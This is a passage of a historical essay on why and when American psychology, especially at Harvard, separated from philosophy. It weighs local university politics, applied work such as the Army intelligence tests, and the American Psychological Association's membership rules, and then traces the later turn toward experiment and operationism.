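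By this time Harvard's psychologists had dedicated posts, a large laboratory, their own series of published studies and a degree that could consist mostly of psychology, but they did not get their own department for another 21 years. Harvard's case shows that a laboratory, eminent staff and specialised doctoral training were not enough, even together, to produce a separate department. It does not show whether a university could have created a lasting department without them.

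### The years after Münsterberg

The First World War ruined Münsterberg's position at Harvard because he defended Germany in public. Shortly before his death, he wrote to the psychologist William Stern that most of his friends in Boston no longer recognised him. He collapsed and died while lecturing in December 1916, after 24 years as the laboratory's director.

Psychology at Harvard then declined. Clark (2026), in *Henry Murray and the Science of Personality*, writes that the department approached nationally prominent psychologists, who refused because philosophers controlled it. He does not name them. Money may have mattered too. In 1919 Harvard offered Edwin Boring, a former student of Titchener, $2,500 to lecture for a year, when Minnesota was offering $3,000. Boring preferred Harvard but accepted a three-year post at Clark University, also for $3,000. The British psychologist William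 McDougall arrived at Harvard in 1920.

Boring left Clark University after falling out with its new president, a geographer who favoured his own subject. He came to Harvard in 1922 as an associate professor on $5,500, turning down $6,500 from Stanford. In *Edwin Garrigues Boring*, S. S. Stevens (1973) describes Boring's task as rescuing psychology "from its near oblivion in the Department of Philosophy". Stevens was Boring's student and later his colleague, so this is probably how Boring saw it too. Boring also wanted to return psychology to pure experiment after Münsterberg's applied work for industry and the courts.

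### Boring's twelve years in the joint department

Boring had practical reasons to want a separate department. The philosophers kept him an associate professor for six years while psychologists his age were being promoted elsewhere. Stevens writes that there was no psychologist to judge Boring, although McDougall, who was senior to him, was there for most of that time. Stevens describes McDougall as distant, so he may have meant that McDougall kept out of such decisions. Boring became a full professor in 1928, the same year he was president of the American Psychological Association.

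For his first two years at Harvard, Boring could not tell who was in charge of the laboratory. He became its director in 1924, when Herbert Langfeld left for Princeton. Money was so short in the early years that he paid the laboratory secretary's $1,000 salary himself, nearly a fifth of his own starting pay.

Boring also had few colleagues. McDougall left for Duke University in 1926 or 1927. Leonard Troland, an expert on vision, gave half his time to the Technicolor film company and died in 1932. When Stevens first visited the laboratory in 1931, he found psychology "a one-professor enterprise". There were younger teachers, but Boring was the only full professor.

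One of the younger teachers was Gordon Allport, who studied personality. When a post opened in 1930, Boring wanted Karl Lashley, known for experiments on how brain damage affects learning in rats. Lashley declined, and according to Clark the philosophers then insisted on Allport, which prevented Boring from choosing someone else like Lashley. This is the clearest known instance of the philosophers' power over a psychology appointment in Boring's time.

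Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, also made appointments that Boring disliked. In 1926 the psychiatrist Morton Prince offered to endow a clinic for teaching and research on abnormal psychology. Lowell accepted and placed it in the Department of Philosophy and Psychology. Boring nominally administered the clinic, but it had its own building, and Prince dealt directly with Lowell. When Prince's health failed in 1928, Boring wanted an experimental psychologist to succeed him. Lowell chose Prince's assistant, Henry Murray, a physician who had come to psychology only two years before. The terms of Prince's gift required a medical degree. A separate psychology department would not have protected Boring from this, because Lowell would still have had to meet the donor's conditions.

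### The interview of February 1934

In February 1934 Boring told The Harvard Crimson that he hoped and expected to see "the complete split between Psychology and Philosophy" in a few weeks. He said people had been talking about it for more than twelve years, so the talk began around the time he arrived or a little earlier. In 1933 the university had decided to wait for its new president, the chemist James Bryant Conant, who approved the split that winter without comment.

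The only reason Boring gave for the delay was that Harvard wanted as few departments as possible. He added that people generally understood that the split was not part of Conant's plan, because Conant was supporting a merger of physiology, zoology and botany at the same time.

Boring also said that all the great colleges in America had already separated the two subjects, which was nearly true. Illinois, Smith, Yale and Michigan had done so, and Wesleyan did so in 1912, according to the university's *Psychology*. At Dartmouth, psychology left philosophy in 1900–01 for a joint department with education. By 1929, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth's Intellectual Life*, the college had separate departments of philosophy, psychology and education.

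The best evidence for Boring's claim comes from Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher who had no reason to exaggerate in favour of a split. He wrote the chapter on psychology in Harvard's official history of 1930. *The Behavioral Sciences at Harvard* (1954), a survey by the university's Mason Committee, quotes his remark that Harvard was "almost the only American university" where psychology and philosophy still formed one department.

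But Wellesley apparently still had a joint department, so Boring's claim is wrong if Wellesley counts as a great college. Many of the known separations were also recent. Yale, Smith and Michigan all still had joint departments when Boring arrived in 1922, so Harvard fell behind most clearly over the next ten years.

### The separation of 1934–1936

Harvard established the Department of Psychology in 1934, with Boring as chairman. The split was less complete than he had predicted, because psychology and philosophy still belonged to the same division, which Harvard renamed the Division of Philosophy and Psychology. The Department of Social Ethics, which taught about social problems, had already been a separate department within the Division of Philosophy since 1905.

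Pattullo writes that the link through the division lasted until 1936, when psychology could stand alone. The biography *Boring, Edwin Garrigues* also gives 1936 for full independence. SNAC's *Harvard University. Dept. of Philosophy* (2016), an archival note, says that the division ceased to exist in 1939. Psychology may have left in 1936 and the division may have survived on paper until 1939. The difference could matter for the doctorate, which the division administered under the rules of 1913. The psychologists may not have fully controlled that degree until the link ended.

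The move changed less in the building, where the psychologists stayed on the upper floors of Emerson Hall until 1946, twelve years after they got their own department. In 1935 Boring warned Stevens, who had written a paper for a philosophy journal, that Boring's own best ideas about the theory of knowledge met "nothing but yawns from my colleagues below decks", meaning the philosophers on the first floor. Münsterberg had hoped that sharing a building would keep the two groups talking, but by then it apparently did not.

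Boring did gain more influence over hiring. Lashley came in 1935 or 1936, after refusing an offer in 1930. Clark credits his hiring partly to Conant, who wanted a distinguished experimenter to raise Harvard's standing, so the new department may not have been decisive.

Conant and an outside funder still decided the next difficult case. In December 1936 a committee met at Conant's house to consider promoting Murray. Lashley threatened to return to Chicago if Murray stayed, and Allport was ready to leave if Murray did not. Boring proposed a compromise of two five-year appointments without tenure. Conant hesitated until March 1937, when Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation told him to reassure Murray that he was staying. Conant took this as a sign that the foundation would keep paying for the clinic, and he made the appointment. The philosophers had supported Murray, but the psychologists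 now disagreed about what psychology was. By 1944 such differences were threatening to split the department, according to *Interlude III* (Capshew, 2010).

### Why Harvard waited

Boring's explanation, that Harvard wanted few departments, does not fit how the university treated other subjects. It created Social Ethics in 1905, separated education from philosophy in 1906, and separated government from history in 1911. The Harvard Crimson's *Div. of Education Under Prof. Hanus* names only three teachers in the new division of education. Harvard was therefore willing to give a small field its own organisation, at least under Charles W. Eliot, who was president until 1909.

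The Mason Committee offered a better version of Boring's explanation. It found that Harvard usually started new fields inside older departments and was slow to make them independent. Harvard added government to a department's name in 1895, for example, and gave the field its own department 16 years later. It added psychology to the philosophy department's name in 1913 and separated the two 21 years later. By this measure, psychology's wait was not extraordinary. But the pattern doesn't explain why psychology was missing from the department's name until 21 years after Münsterberg arrived.

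Münsterberg's views probably explain much of that earlier period. He believed that philosophy was the true basis for psychology. As director of the laboratory and, for some years, chairman of the philosophy department, he had more power than anyone else to act on that belief. James, Harvard's other eminent psychologist, had gone back to philosophy. A university is unlikely to create a department that its leading psychologist does not want. But Münsterberg's views cannot explain why psychology stayed with philosophy for 18 years after his death.

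The philosophers' prestige made it easier for him to keep the subjects together. His 1901 letter listed twenty teachers and 32 courses, with over a thousand students. The most advanced research courses had 71 graduate students, compared with 34 in history and government, the next largest group. These figures include people working in the psychological laboratory, so the psychologists had helped create the prestige they shared. By the 1920s the connection seems to have become a disadvantage. If Clark is right about the refusals, the philosophers' control was keeping away the people who could have led a separate department.

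A shortage of money and staff may also have delayed the split, though perhaps indirectly. A subject with one full professor had little influence in the faculty and could not easily fill a department's committees. But Harvard did not need to be rich to create a separate department, which required no new building and was founded during the Depression. Boring told the Crimson that he hoped for more professorships, more equipment and eventually a larger laboratory, but he expected these to follow the separation.

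The change of president best explains why the split happened in 1934. The university postponed the decision in 1933 so that Conant could make it, and he approved the split within a year of taking office. It is less clear how much he cared about it. Clark writes that restoring the prestige of Harvard psychology was one of Conant's first concerns and that he established the department for this purpose. Boring, speaking at the time, said that Conant had simply agreed to someone else's proposal. Boring was in a better position to know than Clark, although he may have wanted to avoid presenting a local reform as a presidential campaign. Conant could also have wanted a famous experimenter at Harvard without caring much which department hired him. There is no good evidence that Lowell had ever refused a split, so his departure may have mattered mainly because it gave the university a chance to settle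 an old question.

Boring took no credit for the separation and believed it would have happened without him. As a historian, he likewise argued that a discovery usually owes more to the converging trends of its time than to one person's originality. He was probably right that Harvard would eventually have separated the subjects, because nearly every comparable university had done so. But those universities had acted at very different times, and Harvard could have waited longer, as Wellesley did.

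## Whether testing and applied work caused the separation

Edwin Boring wanted Harvard to have a psychology department, and he also wanted it to do less applied psychology, meaning work for schools, clinics, employers, courts or the army. That makes him an awkward figure for a popular explanation of the split from philosophy, which is that psychologists became independent because people outside the universities found them useful. In full, the argument is:

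1. From the 1890s schools, employers and eventually the army wanted things that psychologists offered and philosophers did not.
2. This demand brought psychology students, money and public standing.
3. Universities responded by giving psychology its own departments.

The argument may explain separate psychology departments better than it explains the association and journals. Psychologists had an association and two journals by 1894, so demand for testing and applied work would have had to be strong very early to account for them. Most of the departments with known founding dates came after the First World War.

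### Mental tests and teacher training

In 1890 James McKeen Cattell published "Mental Tests and Measurements", which gave the mental test its name. It listed ten tests for visitors to his laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, including squeezing a grip meter, reacting to a sound and repeating letters after hearing them once. Young (2014), in *When Psychologists Were Naturalists*, cites the article as an early case of psychologists promoting their science as a way to reform education. Blatter puts more weight on educators, whose appeals in the 1890s drew academic psychologists into public questions. Both accounts may be right, but if Young's is, psychologists helped create the demand for applied work that is supposed to have made them independent of philosophy.

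Testing came up at the Psychological Association's first annual meeting, in 1892, when William Bryan gave preliminary notes on his work in the schools of Springfield, Massachusetts. In 1895 the Association set up a committee under Cattell, which proposed a series of tests and measurements for college students under 27 headings, from colour vision and sensitivity to pain to memory and will power. An examiner was supposed to give them all in an hour. The committee was never discharged, but it seems to have stopped work, and Fernberger found no mention of it after 1900.

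These first tests had little practical value. In 1901 Cattell's student Clark Wissler compared Columbia students' test scores with their grades and found almost no relation. In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a more useful test, a scale of problems in reasoning, memory and judgment, arranged by difficulty. Schools could use it to identify children who needed special teaching. Lewis Terman of Stanford published the best-known American version in 1916.

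Teachers created a steadier demand for psychology than tests did. Teacher-training colleges taught the subject, and G. Stanley Hall involved many teachers in research through the child-study movement. Hall and his students at Clark wrote questionnaires about children's mental lives, and teachers collected the answers. Young stresses that interpreting the answers was still left to trained psychologists, so the movement gave teachers a reason to follow psychology while keeping psychologists in charge.

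Edward Thorndike, who taught at Teachers College, Columbia, from 1899, did experiments that were directly relevant to what schools should teach. In 1901 he and Robert Woodworth had people practise one task, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, and then tested them on similar tasks. The practice helped with the other tasks much less than educators had assumed. This cast doubt on the common argument that studying Latin and geometry trained the mind in general.

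Schools wanted what psychologists offered, but a university could meet that demand without creating a psychology department. Thorndike worked at a college for teachers, and Dartmouth separated psychology from philosophy but joined it with education. By 1912, after twenty years of interest from schools, professors of education seem to have gained more students and money than psychologists had.

### Clinics, courtrooms and streetcars

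Lightner Witmer opened the first psychological clinic in the United States at the University of Pennsylvania in 1896. The university credits him with inventing the term "clinical psychology". A teacher brought him his first case, a schoolboy who could not learn to spell. Witmer found a problem with the boy's eyesight and arranged for glasses and extra teaching. Most of the clinic's early work was of this kind, closer to special education than to the treatment of mental illness.

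Hugo Münsterberg offered psychology to a much wider range of customers. In *On the Witness Stand* (1908) he criticized judges for relying on common sense about memory and perception, which psychologists could measure. In 1907 he had gone to Idaho for the murder trial of the union leader "Big Bill" Haywood. He also devised a test for streetcar drivers. They turned a crank to move a printed card past a window and called out where the figures on it, which stood for pedestrians, horses and cars, would cross the track. His student Harold Burtt studied street lighting on Intervale Avenue in the Bronx by having observers search for targets.

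Applied work could earn psychologists respect, but it could also damage their reputation. Blatter describes lawyers who opposed psychologists in the courtroom, labour advocates who thought industrial psychology served employers, and vocational counsellors who preferred common sense to impersonal tests. In 1909 a Chicago newspaper printed an anonymous poem, "Omniscient Muensterberg", which made fun of Münsterberg's advice on everything from infants' food to the stars. Witmer, who ran a clinic himself, complained that Münsterberg was hawking his "psychological wares in the market place".

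Doing applied work also did not determine what a psychologist thought about philosophy. Witmer fits the causal argument well, since in 1896 he both tried to have the Association limit its program to psychology and opened his clinic. But Münsterberg, the most prominent applied psychologist in the country, was also the leading defender of psychology's place in philosophy. Titchener had little interest in practical work and ran his laboratory inside a school of philosophy, while Boring, who shared his taste for pure experiment, wanted a separate department. If usefulness pulled psychology away from philosophy, it must have done so mainly by influencing presidents, trustees and donors rather than psychologists.

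### The army tests of 1917 and 1918

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, then president of the Psychological Association, organised psychologists for war work. Their largest project was testing recruits' intelligence. Yerkes (1919) explains in *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council* that the original aim was to find men who were mentally unfit to serve. Officers soon also wanted help choosing men for promotion and special training. Yerkes's committee prepared its methods in the summer of 1917, and the army tried them in four camps that November and December. In January 1918 the War Department approved testing for all enlisted men, company officers and candidates for officer training.

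Recruits who could read and write English well took the Army Alpha, a written test with items such as arithmetic problems and analogies. The others took the Army Beta, which examiners explained mostly by gestures and simple commands. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes the Beta's seven parts. Among other things, men traced a path through mazes, counted the cubes in a drawing, replaced numbers with symbols from a key, and drew the missing part of a picture, such as a pig's tail. They had at most three minutes for each part. The examiners added up the scores and converted the total to a letter grade from A to D–. About 30 per cent of the draftees tested in 1918 took the Beta.

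By 1 January 1919 the examiners had tested 1,726,000 men, about 41,000 of them officers. In a large camp they could test between one and two thousand recruits a day. The army trained examiners at a new school of military psychology at Fort Oglethorpe, Georgia. Yerkes says about 100 officers and 300 enlisted men trained there, while Lollar, Hamilton and Woody (2026), in *From the US Military to American Prisons*, give 68 and 226, relying on a 1927 history of the army's medical department. Even the lower figures total nearly 300 people, about the size of the whole Psychological Association in 1913.

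The army made much less use of the scores than these numbers suggest. Between late April and the end of November 1918, examiners recommended 7,749 men for discharge, 9,871 for labour battalions and 9,432 for development battalions, which gave weaker recruits preliminary training. Together they made up fewer than one in fifty of the men tested. Warne and colleagues give almost identical percentages for men the army actually discharged or reassigned, but Yerkes's figures are for recommendations, so even fewer men may have been affected.

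For everyone else, commanding officers decided how to use the scores. Some ignored them, and others used them to spread high and low scorers evenly among their units. Warne and colleagues conclude that the scores had little or no noticeable effect on most men's army careers, and that the army discharged nobody because of a score alone. They were defending the Beta as a good test by the standards of its time, so they had no motive to play down its importance.

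Yerkes was more enthusiastic, reporting that about 75 per cent of regimental and company commanders approved of the work and wanted it to continue. But he counted only commanders who were "more or less familiar" with the ratings, and he gathered their opinions at the end of the four-camp trial, before testing spread to the rest of the army. The army ended the testing program soon after the war, when it had far fewer recruits to classify. A separate committee under Walter Dill Scott, a psychologist of advertising, classified soldiers by job skills and had a better reputation than the testing program.

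*World War I intelligence testing and the development of psychology* (Samelson, 1977) is the best-known sceptical account. Samelson doubted that the tests had done the army much practical good, and he distrusted histories that repeated the psychologists' own claims of success. His doubts weaken the idea that the army valued psychology for its results. They do less to weaken the argument that testing caused the separation, because it would have been enough for university presidents and the public to believe that the tests worked.

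History Matters' *The March of the Psychos* credits the army tests with giving the young profession new credibility, but also with starting a public argument about their validity and what they meant for American democracy. In 1922 Terman declared that nothing about an individual was as important as his IQ, and the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the testers' claims in the *New Republic*. Yerkes had already written that teachers and industrial managers were expecting new things from mental testing. The war made psychologists famous, and psychology's position in the universities improved in the same years. Evidence that any university created a psychology department because of this fame is harder to find.

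### Psychologists for hire

Cattell, whom Columbia had dismissed in 1917, founded the Psychological Corporation in 1921 to sell tests and psychologists' services, and psychologists held its shares. It earned little in its first years, so it can't have paid for much university expansion, but it gave the profession a way to do business under its own name.

*The 1920s*, a chapter in the textbook *History of Psychology 101*, describes other kinds of paid work. In 1924 Morris Viteles began a program for selecting, training and evaluating Philadelphia transit employees. John B. Watson, who had lost his university post in 1920, became a vice-president of a New York advertising firm. The chapter estimates that only about a thousand psychologists in the country did applied work. Even that may be too high, because the American Psychological Association had only about 1,100 members and associates in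 1930, and many of them were professors or graduate students.

Universities also began to use psychologists' services. Donald Paterson, who moved to Minnesota in 1921, started a program there that used tests to help students choose courses and careers. He later supervised 88 doctoral dissertations and 300 master's theses. Advising students was a more direct way for psychologists to gain academic power than testing soldiers, since a dean who relied on their advice had a reason to support them. But a dean could get the same advice from psychologists in a joint department with philosophy.

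Applied psychology also grew partly because academic psychology had already grown. *The 1920s* points out that new and larger university programs produced psychologists who needed jobs, and many of them looked to industry. But the two did not always depend much on each other. Viteles helped found industrial psychology while teaching at Pennsylvania, yet he remained the only person in the department who worked on it.

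### Papers at the Association's meetings

Fernberger's count of the papers at the Psychological Association's meetings is the best available evidence of when applied work became important to psychologists. He sorted 1,381 papers from 1892 to 1928 by field. The first applied paper came in 1902 and the next in 1908. Clinical papers were rare until 1912, when their number rose to more than five times that of the previous five years. The number of applied papers grew markedly from 1917. Experimental papers were the most numerous overall.

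These categories make the early demand look smaller than it was. Fernberger counted educational psychology separately, and the first paper in that category dates from 1898, before any that he called applied. Bryan's report on the Springfield schools came even earlier, so Fernberger must have put it under another heading. He also warned that program committees sometimes put papers in whichever session had room. Educational psychologists often presented their work at other societies' meetings.

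Even with these corrections, the dates do not suit the idea that applied work created the Association and its journals.

| Period | Applied work | Steps towards independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1887–1894 | Cattell's list of tests; early work in schools | Two journals, the Psychological Association and most of the leading laboratories |
| 1895–1904 | Witmer's clinic; Thorndike's work at Teachers College; first applied paper | Philosophers get their own association; Illinois creates a psychology department |
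| 1905–1916 | Binet's scale comes into use in America; clinical papers multiply | The Association's stricter membership rule of 1906 |
| 1917–1934 | Army tests; Psychological Corporation; growth in applied papers | Departments at Smith, Yale, Michigan and Harvard |

The dates when departments separated fit the argument better. Four of the universities whose dates are known separated the subjects between 1923 and 1934, after the army tests had made psychology famous. But other things also changed in those years, including student numbers and the people in charge. Illinois had already separated them in 1904, when the Association had heard only one applied paper.

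### Applied psychologists and the Association

While outside demand was growing, the professors who ran the Psychological Association made full membership harder for applied psychologists to get. Until 1921 a permanent post in psychology could qualify a candidate who had published nothing. That year a committee of Boring, Terman and Knight Dunlap persuaded the members to stop counting posts. The committee argued that so many special positions had appeared, "especially in non-academic fields of psychology", that nobody could tell what they meant. Candidates now needed published research and, with rare exceptions, a doctorate based partly on a psychological dissertation.

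The rule did not exclude psychologists for doing applied work. Terman was an applied psychologist, and a clinician who published research could still join. But a psychologist who tested children all day in a school had little time to write papers, while a professor published as part of the job. Fewer people won election over the next five years.

By 1924 the Association's leaders could see that this left out many people who worked in psychology, so they proposed a lower grade, the associate. Anyone who worked full time in psychology or had a suitable doctorate could apply. Associates could take part in the meetings but could not vote or hold office. The Association elected the first 45 in 1925, though Fernberger elsewhere dates the new grade to 1926. In 1927 the members opened it to graduate students, and more than 200 people became associates the next year. Full membership became harder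 to get at about the same time, because the Council now expected at least two publications beyond the doctoral thesis. The Association elected only six new full members in 1929, and by 1930 more than half of the people in the Association could not vote.

The Association had more trouble deciding whether to supervise applied work. In 1915 the members passed a resolution by Guy Whipple that discouraged unqualified people from using mental tests for diagnosis, but they could not enforce it. In 1919, after talks with a separate society of clinical psychologists, they created a clinical section within the Association. In 1921 they adopted a plan to certify "consulting psychologists" who were competent to judge a person's mental condition. Applicants normally needed a doctorate in psychology, education or medicine and had to pay $35, seven times the Association's ordinary dues after 1923.

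Only 25 members applied before the January 1923 deadline. The certification committee then suggested extending the scheme to educational and industrial psychologists, cutting the fee to $5, and considering certificates for people who worked under supervision and could not join the Association. The members voted this down. Proposals for educational and industrial sections also failed, the first after a questionnaire drew 175 replies but no agreement.

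In 1926 the committee asked what the Association would do if someone accused a certified psychologist of misconduct. It doubted that scientists would act together against a colleague who was fighting for his professional life. "Scientific men are predominantly schizoid", it wrote, apparently meaning that they preferred to pursue their own aims. It considered this an argument for organising professional psychologists separately. The next year a second committee, under Margaret Washburn, concluded that certification was not feasible, and the members abolished it by 78 votes to 20. The Association had certified about 25 people, and Fernberger published their names, he believed for the first time.

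His explanation of the failure is convincing. The standards were so high that the people who met them did not need a certificate, and most of the routine testers whom the Association particularly wanted to control were outside it. He added that the Association was "a scientific rather than a professional body". Many applied psychologists evidently agreed, and in 1937 they founded the American Association for Applied Psychology, with sections for clinical, consulting, educational and industrial work. The two bodies reunited in 1945, when the older one reorganised to give applied psychologists a larger place.

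This history rules out the simple claim that psychologists left philosophy to become a profession. The people who controlled their association in the 1920s still defined a psychologist by research, and applied psychologists had to leave it for a time to get an organisation that served their interests. Outside demand may still have made psychology independent, since professors could benefit from the fame of mental testing while refusing to let testers vote.

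### O'Donnell, Danziger and the demand for useful knowledge

Several historians nevertheless treat applied work as central to the separation. John O'Donnell argues in *The Origins of Behaviorism* (1985) that early psychologists could not keep their university posts by laboratory work alone. They had to persuade administrators that their subject was useful, above all to education, and this pressure favoured people who studied behaviour and individual differences over those who analysed consciousness. On O'Donnell's account, Watson's behaviourism provided a theory for practices many psychologists had already adopted.

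Kurt Danziger's explanation starts with who held power over psychologists. In Germany, experimenters depended on philosophers for their careers, so they had to show that their work mattered to philosophy. In America they depended more on university presidents and trustees, many of whom had ties to business and politics and wanted knowledge that would help them manage people. Danziger adds in *Constructing the Subject* (1990) that this demand changed psychologists' methods. School administrators had to make decisions about large numbers of children, and averages and rankings were more useful to them than a trained observer's report of a sensation.

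German psychologists had laboratories before American psychologists did, yet they stayed in chairs of philosophy for longer. This counts against the view that experiment alone separated the subjects. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of demand for testing and applied work, because German universities were also built around single professors rather than departments with many members. An American university could therefore add a psychologist, and later a department, much more easily than a German one could add a chair.

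Young objects instead to Danziger's division of early research into three models: laboratory experiments at Leipzig, clinical studies in Paris, and studies of whole populations at Clark. In her view, this division leaves out the teachers who collected much of the data and hides what the models had in common, such as their reliance on trained experts. Her evidence makes it harder to separate a pure science that came first from an applied one that came later, because psychologists were using questionnaires on matters of public interest in the 1880s and 1890s, while their laboratories were still opening.

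Mills (1998), in *Control*, agrees with O'Donnell that behaviourism grew out of American society rather than psychology alone, and he dates its beginnings to the 1880s. But he also gives a reason for separation unrelated to customers, which is that any new profession has to distinguish itself from its nearest academic neighbours, and psychology's was philosophy. *Social Turn in the Historiography of Psychology and Institutional Independence of Psychology* goes further than any of these accounts and argues that psychology won recognition as a profession more than as a science. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Association's rules, or with Illinois's decision to treat psychology as a science years before psychology had a department there.

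O'Donnell and Danziger are most persuasive in explaining which kind of psychology succeeded. Applied psychologists had little use for introspection, because a school or a streetcar company wanted to know what people could do. As more psychologists measured performance, they had less in common with philosophers who analysed experience. Applied work could therefore have helped separate the two subjects indirectly, by changing what psychologists did, even at universities whose presidents and trustees were not thinking about schools or factories.

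### Comparing the causes

Growing enrollment is a strong rival explanation for why psychology gained its own departments. American colleges and universities had about 157,000 students in 1890 and about 1.5 million in 1940. Psychology courses needed more teachers, and one or two psychologists could not run a department the way ten could. Many students took psychology because they planned to teach, so enrollment was partly a result of applied demand. But size alone did not produce independence. Michigan's introductory psychology course was one of the largest in its college while philosophers still controlled the budget, and Harvard separated the subjects when psychology had only one full professor.

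Universities were also splitting many other subjects into separate departments as they grew. Harvard separated government from history though government had no equivalent of the army tests, so a field did not need a new outside market to get its own department. This general expansion explains why a separate psychology department seemed a normal request by the 1920s, but not why some universities created one twenty or thirty years before others.

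The intellectual differences between psychology and philosophy best explain what happened in the associations and journals. Experimenters wanted more time for experiments at meetings, and they were complaining about philosophical papers in the mid-1890s, when applied work had hardly begun to appear on the program. But these differences were much the same at Illinois and Harvard, which separated the two subjects thirty years apart, so they don't explain when each university acted.

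Local politics mattered most in determining when a particular university separated psychology from philosophy. Michigan acted when the head of philosophy died and Harvard when a new president arrived, while Smith had a president who favoured psychology. None of these events had much to do with mental testing. Demand for applied work may still have made the decisions easier by enlarging the field and making it respectable.

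If so, applied work contributed little to the first associations and journals, but probably contributed something to the new departments of the 1920s and 1930s. How much is uncertain, because the evidence is mostly timing. A trustees' minute or dean's letter that gave demand from schools or employers as the reason for a new department would be much stronger evidence, but the recorded reasons for Illinois, Michigan and Harvard are different.

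## What separation did to psychology and philosophy

Psychology grew as psychologists left philosophy departments. The American Psychological Association had 375 members in 1916 and 3,231 members and associates in 1942 (Fernberger, 1943, *The American Psychological Association 1892-1942*). Much of this growth would probably have happened without separation, because enrollment and applied work were expanding. Separation is more likely to have affected what psychologists and philosophers studied and whom they listened to.

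### The decline of theoretical papers

Fernberger sorted fifty years of meeting papers into ten fields, one of which covered general, theoretical and philosophical papers. There were 28 such papers in 1899, more than half of that year's program. After 1906 only three years had more than ten, and no year after 1926 had more than eight. The program had grown to 190 papers by 1940, so such papers made up at most about 4 per cent of it that year.

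The first part of this decline followed from the split, since philosophical papers almost disappeared once philosophers had their own association. But the number of theoretical papers had already fallen by 1906, when Illinois was one of the few universities with a separate psychology department, so separate departments cannot have caused that drop. After that, the number of theoretical papers stayed fairly level while psychologists presented many more papers of other kinds. Graduate students had their own sessions from 1923, and by Fernberger's count they gave only one purely theoretical paper in the first six years. They had only a short time to speak, which gave them good reason to present experiments.

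Psychologists remained more interested in theory than the meeting programs suggest. The *Psychological Review* still published theoretical work and, according to *Fifty Volumes of the Psychological Review*, eventually accepted only articles that were mainly about theory.

A German journal changed in a similar way. Wendt and Wolfradt (2022), in *Theoretical psychology*, studied a century of *Psychologische Forschung*, which was closely associated with Berlin's Gestalt psychologists. Its articles shifted from theoretical discussion towards experiments, and from long pieces by one person to short ones by several. German psychologists held chairs of philosophy longer than Americans did, so specialisation may explain the change better than separation does. The comparison is imperfect, because the journal made English its standard language in 1974 and its later contributors wrote for much the same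 readers as the Americans did.

### Allport's survey of the journals

Gordon Allport, whom Harvard's philosophers had wanted in 1930, was president of the American Psychological Association in 1939. *The Psychologist's Frame of Reference* (Allport, 1940) covers more than 1,600 articles from fourteen leading journals, taken from every tenth year between 1888 and 1938. Allport and Jerome Bruner classified the articles under 32 headings, and they agreed 91 per cent of the time when both judged the same articles.

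Articles on the relation of mind and body had become less common, and writers on the subject now usually denied that there was a problem to solve. Writers asked less often what intelligence or attention really is, and more often how to use such words without implying that they name real things. Researchers relied less on what people said and more on animals, which appeared in 3.5 per cent of the articles from 1888 and 1898 and in over 15 per cent of those from 1938. Nearly half of the recent articles used statistics.

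Psychologists had turned from the philosophy of mind to the philosophy of their own methods. They were still doing philosophy, since what a scientific concept means is a philosophical question.

Allport thought psychologists had turned to rats partly for prestige. "By studying rats, not men, we gain status as scientists", he told them. A colleague had challenged him to name one psychological problem that researchers could not solve with rats, and Allport thought of cathedrals, puns, suicide and people laughing at Mickey Mouse. He studied human personality, so he had a stake in the complaint. His counts confirm the trend but not the motive. Researchers might also have chosen rats because an experimenter can control everything a rat eats and learns.

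### Operationism

The most influential of the new ideas about method was operationism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure used to measure it. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman proposed it in 1927. On his view, measuring a field with a tape and measuring it by sighting along beams of light involve, strictly speaking, two different concepts of length.

Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, uses anger to illustrate how operational definitions work in psychology. Researchers cannot measure anger directly, so they measure something that goes with it, such as a loud voice or high blood pressure, and treat that as its definition. The method is attractive because two psychologists who disagree about whether anger is a feeling, a brain state or a way of behaving can still compare their results. William James had wanted a similar truce in 1892, but his required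 everyone to accept mental states as the basic datum.

Taken literally, operationism has the serious flaw that no measure can be wrong, because each procedure defines its own concept. Suppose a man's blood pressure suggests that he is angry but his quiet voice suggests that he isn't. Researchers would normally ask which measure is more accurate, but a literal operationist would have to say that there are two kinds of anger. *Operationism again* makes the same objection about length, arguing that several measurements can be of the same length only if length is something apart from the act of measuring. Allport added that researchers study learning in countless ways and need some prior idea of learning to decide which procedures belong together.

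He did not object to a weaker version, in which researchers explain a term by describing a typical case. This is good advice, and probably all that most experimenters needed.

Harvard's psychologists took up the philosophical idea of operationism while they still shared a department with the philosophers. *Psychological Operationisms at Harvard* reconstructs the debates there among Edwin Boring, B. F. Skinner and S. S. Stevens before Stevens published his well-known papers on operationism in 1935. Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Separation therefore can't have caused operationism at Harvard, though it may have affected how long psychologists held on to the strict version.

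Psychologists' dealings with the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, are evidence of this. The positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by logic alone or if observation can verify it. *Operationism Analysed Operationally* (Hart, 1940) quotes Stevens describing operationism as a revolution in physics, behaviourism as one in psychology and logical positivism as one in philosophy. By the mid-1930s the positivist Rudolf Carnap and others were loosening their test of meaning because it was too strict. According to *The Cult of Empiricism in Psychology, and Beyond* (Toulmin and Leary, 1985), psychologists hardly noticed and kept to the earlier version. This is plausibly because they and the philosophers read different journals. But Harvard's psychologists worked upstairs from the philosophers until 1946, so working nearby was evidently not enough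 to keep them up to date.

### The "cult of empiricism"

Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, and David Leary, a historian of psychology, argued more broadly that from the 1920s American experimental psychologists treated empiricism as a creed that was more important to accept than to understand. Physicists and biologists had kept debating the nature of matter, force and life for most of a century after their subjects became experimental, but American psychologists came to regard such debates as a sign of professional unsoundness.

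Wilhelm Wundt had not wanted psychology to be limited to experiments. He thought they suited sensation and other simple processes, but that language, myth and custom needed historical and comparative study. His American followers mostly took up the experimental work and left those other subjects to linguists and anthropologists.

Toulmin and Leary break the creed into three beliefs: that psychologists had to control their observations strictly, that they could not theorise beyond what those observations supported, and that by following these rules they would discover laws that applied to everyone, whatever their culture or period.

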